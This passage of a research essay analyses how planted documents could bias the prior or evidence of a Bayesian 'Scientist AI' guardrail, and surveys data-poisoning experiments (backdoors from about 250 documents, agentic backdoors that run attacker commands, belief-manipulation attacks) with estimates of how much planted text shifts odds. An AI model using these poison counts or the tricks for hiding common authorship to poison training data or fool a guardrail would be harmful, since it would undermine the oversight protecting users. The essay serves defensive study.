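Many Bayesians would reply that this matters little in good science, because good science collects enough data to overwhelm any reasonable prior. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage argued in 1963 that people call empirical research objective partly because opinions that initially differ come to roughly agree. Simon Huttegger, whom Nielsen and Stewart quote, holds that "diverging opinions are just a sign that not enough evidence has accumulated yet".

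The objection is correct for many questions. If each test yields 0.5 nats, five tests offset a ninefold change in the prior odds, and a laboratory might run them in an afternoon. Planting documents about the boiling point of a common solvent would achieve nothing against a system that could measure it. The objection also suggests the right remedy in the coating example, which is a better kind of test. The engineer might find a bridge that received the same coating eleven years ago, in a condition twenty times as probable under H2 as under H1. That one inspection would outweigh the planted text and move the tampered system to odds of more than 2 to 1 for H2.

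The calculation depends on how well the data separate the hypotheses, whereas the objection assumes that it depends on the amount of data. A field can have enormous datasets and still have little evidence on a particular question, such as the effects of a drug after thirty years or the cause of an event that happened once. An attacker can choose such a question. Lin's encyclopedia entry records the general worry that the long run in which opinions merge "might be too long". People often have to decide before then, like the engineer who has to choose a coating this year.

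The delay of 44 observations assumes that observations keep arriving whatever the system believes, which may not hold if the system decides which experiments to run. Suppose it ranks experiments by how much it expects to learn from them, and one available test would settle whether H1 or H2 is true. With the clean posterior of 0.545 for H2, the expected gain from this test is 0.69 nats. With the tampered posterior of 0.118, it is 0.36 nats. If the planted text had made the prior odds 99 to 1, it would be 0.065 nats. Stronger tampering therefore makes the system give a lower rank to the experiment that would correct its belief.

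## What the Scientist AI safety argument assumes about priors and data

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, have proposed Scientist AI, a system whose safety would depend on an honest Bayesian posterior (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). It would estimate how probable statements are without pursuing goals of its own. Researchers could use it to assess hypotheses, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when the estimated risk of harm is too high. A guardrail with a biased posterior could approve actions that it should block.

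### A predictor with a fixed target

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematical argument. The central component is a neural network called the Predictor, written Q, which estimates the probability that a statement y is true given a context x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05, meaning a 5% chance of rain that day rather than a 5% chance of that sentence appearing in text.

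The correct answer to every query follows from a prior and a dataset:

- P₀ is the prior. It covers all the statements that the system can express, and also the causal models that might link them. A causal model is a program that specifies how the truth of each statement depends on other statements and on chance. Every causal model must have a prior above zero.
- Dₙ is the dataset, a fixed list of n observations, each written as a statement that the system takes to be true.
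- Pₙ is the posterior, which comes from conditioning the prior on the dataset: Pₙ(y|x) = P₀(y|x, Dₙ).

Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly, because that would mean summing over an enormous number of possible worlds. Training therefore adjusts Q to approximate Pₙ. The argument requires a training loss, J, that equals zero if Q matches Pₙ on every query and is positive otherwise.

### How the target is meant to exclude hidden goals

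Ordinary language models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward them for responses that people like. Bengio and his colleagues worry that both steps can produce goals that nobody intended. Their remedy is to define a single correct probability for each query the Predictor receives. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden goal could influence which one the system gave. With only one correct answer, any such influence causes an error and raises the loss.

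Training must also not depend on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer, a requirement the researchers call consequence-invariance. LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to forecast the result. The player could forecast a defeat and then lose on purpose, and a training process that rewarded forecasts for coming true might favour this strategy. Scientist AI's training would compare each answer only with the posterior from a dataset collected beforehand, so influencing events would earn no reward.

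This leaves the imperfect predictors that training produces on the way to Pₙ. The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the chance that one of them is dangerous:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same loss, before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The inequality takes a few lines to prove if one assumes that C exists. The argument that both numbers are small is informal and relies on the idea that a serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes.

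Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users over 100 risky turns each, the guardrail would have to approve 10,000 harmful replies. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 1% figure is illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

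### Why the theorem does not cover tampering

Both the training loss and the definition of "dangerous" use Pₙ. The designers choose a harmful event and compare its log-odds under Pₙ if the guarded system releases its answers with its log-odds under Pₙ if the system withholds everything. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing the answers raises the log-odds by more than a limit the designers set.

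If someone tampers with the prior or the data to steer the posterior to P′ₙ, accuracy and safety are both measured against P′ₙ. A predictor that matches P′ₙ has zero loss, so it counts as perfectly accurate. It also counts as safe if P′ₙ assigns little risk to the system's answers.

The bridge coating shows how this could happen. The chance that the coating fails within fifteen years was 54% under the clean posterior and 16% under the tampered one. Suppose the designers list such a failure as a harm, and an engineer who receives no answer will use an older coating with a 5% chance of failing. Releasing a favourable answer raises the log-odds of failure by 3.1 under the clean posterior and by 1.3 under the tampered one. If the limit on this increase is 2, a system using the clean posterior withholds the answer, but one using the tampered posterior releases it. An analyst who checked that decision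 with the tampered posterior would also get 1.3 and approve it.

The argument from coordinated mistakes does not cover this case either. It assumes that a predictor is unlikely to deviate from Pₙ in 10,000 places that all serve one harmful plan. If planted text has made the posterior probability of harm too low for one kind of reply, all 10,000 misjudgments follow from that one error. None of them deviates from Pₙ, so none adds to the loss.

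Consequence-invariance does not protect against a poisoned prior, because the posterior satisfies it whatever the prior. Its formal definition requires the Predictor to treat alike any futures that the prior treats alike. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this "provides neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior". More computing power does not help either. It brings Q closer to its target, which is an advantage when the target has not been steered, but a well-trained predictor would reproduce a steered posterior more faithfully than a poorly trained one.

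A more cautious guardrail would be harder to fool. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an earlier blog post by Bengio, proposes rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. If "plausible" means a posterior above 1%, the ninefold tampering in the coating example fails, because the hypothesis of early failure still has a probability of 11.8%. The attacker would need a factor of about 119 instead of nine to push it below the threshold. However, such a guardrail would block many harmless actions, and an attacker could make it block more by raising the probability of a hypothesis that predicts major harm.

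### The limits that the researchers state

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They list a neutral prior and dataset among the four ingredients of their safety case, and say that both should serve purely as inputs to knowledge. They separately raise the concern that someone might engineer the prior or the data collection so that Pₙ steers the system towards harm. Their guarantees apply to misalignment that arises within the Predictor, and leave open whether Pₙ identifies the relevant hazards.

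The Scientist AI safety argument also assumes that nobody has selected the data adversarially to bring about a particular effect. Its proponents believe that such a selection would be difficult and very unlikely to occur by accident, but they leave these attacks out of their analysis. They claim only partial protection against data poisoning, and none against attacks that systematically affect the training distribution or the software that prepares the data.

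Bengio has made similar assumptions elsewhere. The blog post assumes that the data are genuine and "not consistently erroneous", since otherwise the posterior could point to completely wrong conclusions. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he described the target as the posterior that follows if "somebody gives us a fairly uninformed flat prior".

These limits are reasonable for a theorem about hidden goals, but they mean the theorem provides no assurance against an attacker who plants text. Any protection against such an attacker has to come from the design of the prior and the handling of the data.

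### A prior based on length

The prior that Bengio's group has in mind favours short theories. If a theory takes L bits to write down in some chosen language, its prior is proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves it. These values don't come from a language model or from published text, so planted documents can't shift the prior odds the way they can in systems such as Ellis's.

A prior of this kind also addresses a worry that the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2016, that some hypotheses might explain the data well while also encoding hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that the goals would take extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits would cut a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more bits than that. They add that planning a takeover would use computing capacity that the network needs for its predictions.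 They still think the threat is not well enough understood.

Length is a much weaker defence against an ordinary false claim, which need not be longer than the truth. "This coating lasts for decades" is about as short as "this coating fails after ten years". The choice of language also matters, because encoding the two theories differently could easily change their relative length by just over three bits, which is enough to produce the ninefold change in the coating's prior odds. The 2025 proposal calls this choice an important question but does not settle it.

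Bengio's blog post suggests one way that planted papers could influence the prior after all. A published theory could have a very short description, because the system could cite the paper or Wikipedia entry that contains it. Picking one paper out of 100 million takes about 27 bits. If a theory would take 60 bits to spell out, publishing it would shorten its description by 33 bits and multiply its prior by about nine billion. Published rivals could be shortened in the same way, so the advantage would be over unpublished theories. To prevent this, the designers could fix the language and its list of citable works before collecting the data, and admit only works that they have vetted.

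Some critics of the programme object that observation cannot identify the correct causal model without further assumptions or experiments. Bengio makes the same point in the blog post, noting that several causal models can fit even an infinite amount of observational data. His answer is to keep all of them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system would average over both and would not seek an experiment to decide between them. This avoids false certainty but does not reduce the effect of an engineered prior. Experimental results in the dataset can narrow the choice, and the 2026 paper also rules out models in which an effect precedes its cause.

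Critics also object to the requirement that at least one of the causal models be correct. They argue that verifying this would require the same test of the system's world model that a safety guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. Bengio's group relies on the generality of natural language, mathematics and code, which can express every known scientific model. This makes it plausible that the set includes a correct model, but gives little indication of how much prior weight that model has.

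### Treating a paper as evidence that someone made a claim

The main defence against planted text is contextualization, recording a text as "source S claimed X" instead of treating X as a fact. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, stored with its source, venue and date. For example, the dataset might accurately record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, even though that claim is false.

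The system treats the claim itself as a latent variable, which it must infer because it cannot observe it. If a record shows that an author claimed X, the part of the system that proposes explanations must consider "X is true" as one of them, and the author's motives or mistakes may be others. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the sentence, whereas a model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who say it, without necessarily treating the claim as true.

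This changes where planted text enters Bayes' rule. The Predictor starts from random parameters and not from a pretrained language model, so planted documents do not give it a learned prior. They enter through Dₙ, as evidence. Their effect depends on a likelihood ratio:

r = P(the source claims X | X is true) / P(the source claims X | X is false)

If a company would praise its coating whether or not it lasted, r equals 1 and the advertisement has no effect on the odds. If an independent laboratory would be much more likely to report success if the coating worked than if it didn't, r is well above 1. A system that learns which sources are reliable can therefore give planted text little weight without anyone labeling it as false.

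Recording claims as evidence also makes an audit easier. In a pretrained model, the influence of a planted article is spread across billions of parameters. With a contextualized dataset, an investigator can look up the records that support a claim, remove any that came from a suspect source, and see how the posterior changes. The new posterior has a definite value, though finding it in practice would require retraining or a good approximation.

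The defence depends on sorting the records correctly. The mathematics assumes that every observation in Dₙ is true. If the sorting software accepts a fabricated measurement as a factual observation, the system will treat it as certain, and no later evidence can lower its probability. Scientific claims are hard to classify. LawZero's examples of factual statements include "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer", but the 2026 paper says that the system should treat published theories as communication acts. The paper recommends checks for suspicious observations and more caution where errors are possible. It specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, so nobody can yet measure how often planted material would be misclassified.

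### 250 witnesses or one

Even a perfectly sorted dataset doesn't settle how many sources there are. Suppose 250 planted documents, the number that was enough to install a backdoor in a large training experiment, each claim that the new coating lasts for decades. Suppose also that the system gives each document a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, meaning it considers such a claim 10% more probable if the coating really lasts than if it doesn't.

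If the system takes the 250 authors to be independent, it multiplies the ratios:

1.1²⁵⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰

If the system treats the 250 documents as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the odds that the coating lasts rise by a factor of about 20 billion. If it knows that one person wrote them all, the first document may still raise the odds by a factor of 1.1, but the other 249 add nothing, because that person would have written them whether or not the coating lasts.

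Most real cases would lie between these extremes, with the system recognising some of the connections. The table assumes even prior odds and the one year of coating tests, with each honest test again yielding an average of 0.05 nats of evidence for early failure.

| Sources that the system takes to be independent | Factor on the odds that the coating lasts | Posterior probability of early failure | Average number of honest tests needed to offset the factor |
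|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.32 | 19 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 0.10 | 48 |
| 100 | about 14,000 | 0.00009 | 191 |
| 250 | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 477 |

A system that found nine tenths of the duplication, and so counted 25 sources instead of 250, would still be slightly worse off than the system whose prior was tampered with by a factor of nine. About 50 apparently independent documents would defeat the cautious guardrail with its 1% threshold. Trusting each document less does not solve the problem either, because even at a likelihood ratio of 1.01 per document, 250 documents treated as independent multiply the odds by 12.

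The defence therefore depends on detecting common authorship. Bayesian reasoning can do this in principle, by treating "one person wrote all of these" as a hypothesis. Similar phrasing, close publication dates and websites with no history would all be evidence for it. An attacker can hide these signs by using different names, styles and dates. Each record's metadata will not reveal the connection if the attacker invented the bylines.

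Some features of the design could even favour the wrong explanation. Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider whether a claim is true, but not specifically whether several claims share a hidden author. They also expect factual explanations to dominate, because one fact can account for what many people say in many contexts. This is sensible when the speakers have observed the same world independently. When documents are planted, however, a single fact and a single author could each explain the agreement compactly, and the system may choose wrongly if the author is well hidden.

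Detecting a secret campaign could also do more than cancel the planted evidence. If people run such campaigns more often for false claims than for true ones, detection should lower the odds that the claim is true. Attackers would then risk harming their own cause, but they could also exploit this by planting easily detected support for a hypothesis they want to discredit.

No experiments have tested any of this yet. The 2026 paper suggests testing contextualization by, among other things, comparing factual statements with reports of claims and checking that paraphrases and translations receive consistent probabilities. It would also be useful to train small predictors on a false claim that one concealed author makes under many names, and to measure how the claim's posterior probability changes with the number of documents.

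### If the system starts from a pretrained model

This protection assumes that LawZero trains the system from scratch. The 2025 proposal also includes a short-term plan to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues say in 2026 that the full design does not start from a pretrained language model, but that experiments that do could provide evidence about the approach. Such shortcuts are understandable because training a capable model from scratch is very expensive.

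If a Scientist AI starts from a pretrained model, planted text could influence it in two ways. The pretrained model would have been trained on the documents as plain text, not marked as claims, and the Scientist AI would inherit the resulting prior. The same documents could then appear in Dₙ as evidence. Contextualization would affect only their use as evidence.

If the predictor starts from a pretrained model, some of that model's beliefs are likely to survive training, especially on questions that the new data rarely touch. In theory, a predictor that reaches the loss's single minimum matches Pₙ whatever it believed before, but real training stops earlier. Pretraining would also weaken the case for the theorem. The claim that dangerous predictors are rare is about the distribution of predictors before training, and it is more plausible for random networks than for networks that have already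 absorbed a coordinated set of false claims.

Even if LawZero trained the Predictor from scratch and used a pretrained model only to propose explanations, planted text could still keep the model from proposing a rival hypothesis. Bengio regards missing hypotheses as the most serious kind of error in an approximate posterior, because they can make the system confidently wrong about harm. He suggests making sure the system considers every theory in the human scientific literature. This would ensure that published hypotheses, including planted ones, aren't left out, but the system could still miss a correct explanation that nobody has written down yet.

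## Training experiments on how many planted documents are needed

The figure of 250 planted documents comes from experiments with a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish when it sees a trigger, which is much simpler to teach than a changed view of a scientific hypothesis. A few experiments have tried to shift a model's preference between rivals without a trigger, but they used smaller models and mostly needed more text.

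### A backdoor from 250 documents

Researchers who poisoned pretraining data previously made the planted text a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage implies that an attacker needs more documents with each generation of models. At 0.1%, a corpus of 260 billion tokens would need 260 million planted tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

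The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each corpus and used three random seeds for every combination, for a total of 72 models.

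Each planted document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. After training, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

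The attack failed with 100 planted documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The largest model therefore learned the backdoor at a poison rate about 22 times lower than the smallest did. Models of different sizes also learned it at similar stages of training, after training on similar numbers of planted documents.

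Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of planted documents by clean text. In most of their comparisons, model size and corpus size grew together, so the two effects are hard to separate. The runs with half and double the usual text are more informative. They varied the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed, and the attack still worked about equally well.

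The researchers obtained a similar result with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. More examples were needed when many fell into the same training batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

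The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

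Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They studied only a few simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more data.

### Harder behaviours need more text

Later experiments suggest that they do. *SilentCall* (2026) examined a backdoor that makes an AI agent use a software tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples predicted whether the model learned the backdoor, while their share of the data did not. But the threshold was higher than 250. The model never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and often learned it only with about 1,000 or more.

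Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a harder backdoor, which made an agent run an attacker's command, from pretraining through to the finished agent. Several of these researchers had worked on the earlier pretraining studies. Their models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens, so the study did not repeat the earlier work at a larger scale. After tuning, 250 planted documents had no measurable effect at any model size tested. With 2,500, the behaviour appeared on at most 1.4% of test prompts, even though a prompt counted if one of 32 attempts succeeded. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the most effective version worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model.

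Here too, the same number of documents had different effects in models of different sizes. With 50,000 documents and the same trigger, the backdoor worked on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These were single training runs, and Hu and colleagues attribute some of the irregularity at low rates to chance.

Document counts are also hard to compare because documents vary in length. Judging by the rates Hu and colleagues report, their planted documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. Their 2,500 documents therefore contained roughly as many tokens as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used, yet the harder behaviour barely appeared.

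Clean data can sometimes help an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer in German when a user gave the name Michael. In one model, adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones raised the rate of German answers from 0% to 98.7%. In another, with the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were. These experiments used fine-tuning and far higher poison rates than an outsider could expect in pretraining, but they suggest that clean text does not simply dilute the poison.

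### Changing a preference without a trigger

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of belief shifts in pretraining, which they called "belief manipulation". They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The planted documents were short conversations that favoured one side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. Fifty were factual, and the conversations always favoured the false answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

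For each comparison, the researchers generated 50 questions, used 40 in the planted text and kept 10 for testing. They compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability it gave to one favouring the alternative. The poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The effect persisted after instruction tuning and further training on human preferences between answers.

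Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens. An equal split across the hundred comparisons would give each about a million tokens. Their work is sometimes cited for an attack that works at 0.001%, but that attack was a gibberish backdoor. They did not test belief manipulation below 0.1%. Another of their backdoors, meant to make a tuned model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after tuning.

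Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested belief shifts at lower rates and estimated how often planted comments would reach a training corpus. Their experiment is the closest so far to tampering with a prior over rival hypotheses. It used three of the earlier product comparisons: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each comparison, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company for varied reasons, such as safety, cost or comfort. They planted 40 of these and kept 20 for testing.

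The experiments used models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% on about 40 tokens of text per parameter. To score a model, the researchers swapped the two company names in each held-out answer and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the original or the swapped version. A score of 50% means the model favoured each company equally often.

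For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the score was 52.5% without poisoning and 63.7% at the lowest rate, a shift of 11.2 points. After instruction tuning, the shift was 2.3 points.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% means about 520,000 planted tokens. The planted questions and answers averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, which gives about 10,000 passages. Because the researchers had only 40 distinct passages for each comparison, the model saw each one about 260 times.

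By doing the same arithmetic for the other models, we can compare the effect of the number of planted tokens with that of the poison rate. The table lists ten of the 15 poisoned settings, ordered by number of planted tokens. The shifts are from Graf and colleagues, and the token and passage counts are estimates.

| Model parameters | Poison rate | Planted tokens | Planted passages | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after tuning (points) |
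|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 500 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 2,100 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 5,200 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 5,700 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 10,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 12,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 52,000 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
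| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 57,000 | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 100,000 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 1 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the base models, the shift follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than the rate. About 260,000 tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 moved a model trained on 11 times as much clean text by 11.1 points. At a constant rate of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Number thus seems to matter more than rate for some belief shifts as well, although here too the models trained on more text were also larger.

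The shift also levels off at about 20 points. In the last two rows, ten times as much planted text added almost nothing. This may be the most that repeating the same 40 passages can do, in which case more varied passages might produce a larger shift.

### What the preference score measures

A score of 63.7% means that the model assigns a higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's choice on 63.7% of the test questions. A model would score 100% whether it rated that version more probable by 51 to 49 on every question or by 99 to 1. The score therefore does not mean that the model gives Citroen a 63.7% chance of being the better car.

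The score therefore does not give the factor k by which planted text multiplies the prior odds. A rough estimate is possible if the logarithm of the ratio between the two text probabilities follows a bell curve across questions, and poisoning shifts that curve without changing its width. The rise from 52.5% to 63.7% then corresponds to a shift of 0.29 standard deviations. That makes k about 1.3 if the standard deviation is 1 nat and about 2.4 if it is 3 nats. Graf and colleagues published the scores without the underlying ratios, so either value could be right.

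Even factors of this size would reverse the system's ranking of the two hypotheses in the coating example. Reducing the prior odds by a factor of 1.3 would lower the probability of early failure from 0.545 to about 0.47, and a factor of 2.4 would lower it to about 0.33.

The test had only 60 held-out questions, 20 for each of three comparisons. A shift of 11.2 points therefore means that a net total of about seven questions changed sides, and the 2.3-point shift after tuning corresponds to one or two. A shift that small could easily be chance in a single model. However, all 15 tuned models in this part of the experiment leaned further towards the attacker's choice than their clean counterparts did, so some effect probably remained. This is weaker evidence than 15 independent results, because models of the same size share a baseline and all the models answered the same questions.

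Comparing two sentences can also exaggerate a model's preference, as Krestnikov (2026) explains in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. If half of the training text gives one answer in a single form and the other half is split evenly among ten other answers, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the first answer a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.05. The first answer then wins every comparison by ten to one, although it has only half of the total probability. In his experiment with small models, the correct answer won 87.4% of comparisons but had only 59.0% of the probability once he counted all the possible wrong answers.

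Planted passages often share the same phrasing, while genuine opinions about the rival are worded in many different ways. Graf and colleagues' test swaps only the company names, which removes most differences of style, but it still measures preference only in sentences like the attacker's. Systems that score hypotheses by the probability of their text, such as Ellis's, are sensitive to wording in the same way.

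### Why a hypothesis differs from a trigger

Nobody else uses the attacker's trigger phrase, so the model can learn what should follow it only from the planted documents. A scientific hypothesis usually already has papers, textbooks and arguments written about it, so planted text about the hypothesis has to compete with them.

A simple model of learning makes the difference clearer. Suppose a language model gives two rival claims probabilities in proportion to how many passages support each. If a clean passages support h₁ and an attacker adds m more, the odds for h₁ rise by the factor

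k = (a + m) / a = 1 + m/a

A ninefold increase therefore takes eight planted passages for every clean one that supports h₁. The attacker needs 400 planted passages if 50 clean ones already say that the coating lasts for decades, and 40,000 if 5,000 do. The formula does not include the size of the whole corpus, which matters only if a larger corpus also contains more discussion of the hypothesis.

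This suggests why an attack's success could depend on the number of planted documents in one experiment and on their share of the corpus in another. A model needs a certain number of examples to learn a pattern. Once it has learned both sides of a dispute, its probabilities may depend on how often each side appears relative to the other. If the attack uses a trigger, all the text that follows the trigger in the corpus is planted, however large the corpus is, so only the number matters. If the attack targets a widely discussed hypothesis, the attacker may have to plant more documents as the literature grows. The literature on an obscure hypothesis may hardly grow as developers collect more text, so a fixed number could again be enough.

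The formula also implies that a given number of planted passages multiplies the odds of an unpopular hypothesis more than those of a popular one. If 20 passages support a hypothesis and 10,000 support its rival, planting 160 more in its favor raises its odds ninefold, but raises its probability only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Reaching even odds would take almost 10,000 planted passages.

Some experiments support the idea that a model trained on conflicting claims divides its probability between them. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports on four models fine-tuned on pairs of conflicting facts. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL assigned the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models divided theirs about as evenly. Facts without a conflicting version had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.66. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025)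 found that how often a fact appears in ordinary pretraining strongly predicts whether the model recalls it.

Krestnikov tested whether models favour the truth when both sides are equally frequent, as they might if true statements fit together better. He trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, his 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer somewhat more than half of the probability. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct answer 48.8% of the probability, or 49.3% when comparing only answers of equal length. A planted campaign resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors. However, the models were small and the problems artificial, and Krestnikov also found a slight preference for the truth over one other false rule.

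There is also theoretical support for looking at shares. If a fraction ε of the training text is poisoned, the average loss that training reduces is

(1 − ε) × (loss on clean text) + ε × (loss on planted text)

With unlimited data, the best model depends only on this fraction, not on the number of planted documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, use this formula to study how poisoning reduces a model's ability to predict clean text. In their training runs, the damage grew approximately as a power of the poison rate. But an attacker who wants to change one belief can succeed without noticeably damaging the model's general quality. The poisoned agents of Hu and colleagues, for example, matched clean ones on standard benchmarks.

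The product comparisons do not fit the frequency formula very well. The corpus of the 709-million-parameter model was 11 times as large as that of the smallest model and presumably contained about 11 times as much text on cars, aircraft and vaccines. Under the formula, a similar number of planted tokens should have moved the larger model much less, but they moved it slightly more. Larger models may have learned more from each passage. Direct comparisons, such as that Citroen is better than Renault on rough roads, may also have been rare in all the corpora, so that little other text offset the planted passages. The clean models scored between 52% and 55%, so they had almost no consistent preference to overcome.

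Models often start with a stronger leaning for or against a scientific hypothesis. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on documents that supported a false claim. The model's answers typically began to agree with the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Claims that the model initially rated less probable were harder to implant. The training on the claim was concentrated and came at the end of the process, so the numbers do not transfer directly to pretraining. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that in continued pretraining, models preferred the false answer only 5–9% of the time at a poison ratio of 0.1, and 27–33% at 0.5.

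The number of passages an attacker needs depends heavily on whether the effect on a given hypothesis is determined by the number of planted passages or by their share of the corpus. If the effect at 1.3 billion parameters depends on the number, an attacker would still need about 10,000 passages in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. If it depends on the poison rate of 0.001%, the attacker would need 100 million tokens, or about 2 million passages. Researchers could narrow this range by planting the same number of passages about hypotheses with different amounts of existing discussion and measuring the change in odds for each, but none of the experiments described here did this.

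### Base models and tuned models

Instruction tuning removed much of the shift that Graf and colleagues produced, especially in larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. The style of the planted text also mattered. Passages without labels for speaker, question or answer, which would be the hardest to filter out, moved the largest base model by 18.2 points, but their effect vanished after tuning.

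The larger shifts apply to systems that take their prior from a base model, as Ellis's Number Game system did. AutoDiscovery queries a tuned model, so based on these results, planted text should affect it less. The same is true of most systems that ask a model for hypotheses or verdicts, because many developers offer only tuned models.

Tuning may protect less than the drop from 11.2 to 2.3 points suggests. The researchers tested each base model in the format of its planted passages but the tuned models in a standard chat format, and this change could account for part of the decline. The tuning data consisted of general conversations and safety examples, so there is no reason to think it corrected the planted claims. The preference may still be present and reappear when a system words its question differently.

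Zhang and colleagues found stronger effects after tuning, with belief shifts surviving two stages of it in models with up to 7 billion parameters. More planted text cannot explain the difference, because they used about a million tokens per comparison, while the largest model of Graf and colleagues saw 52 million tokens on a single comparison at the highest rate. The two groups used different tuning data and different planted conversations, and it is not clear which difference mattered.

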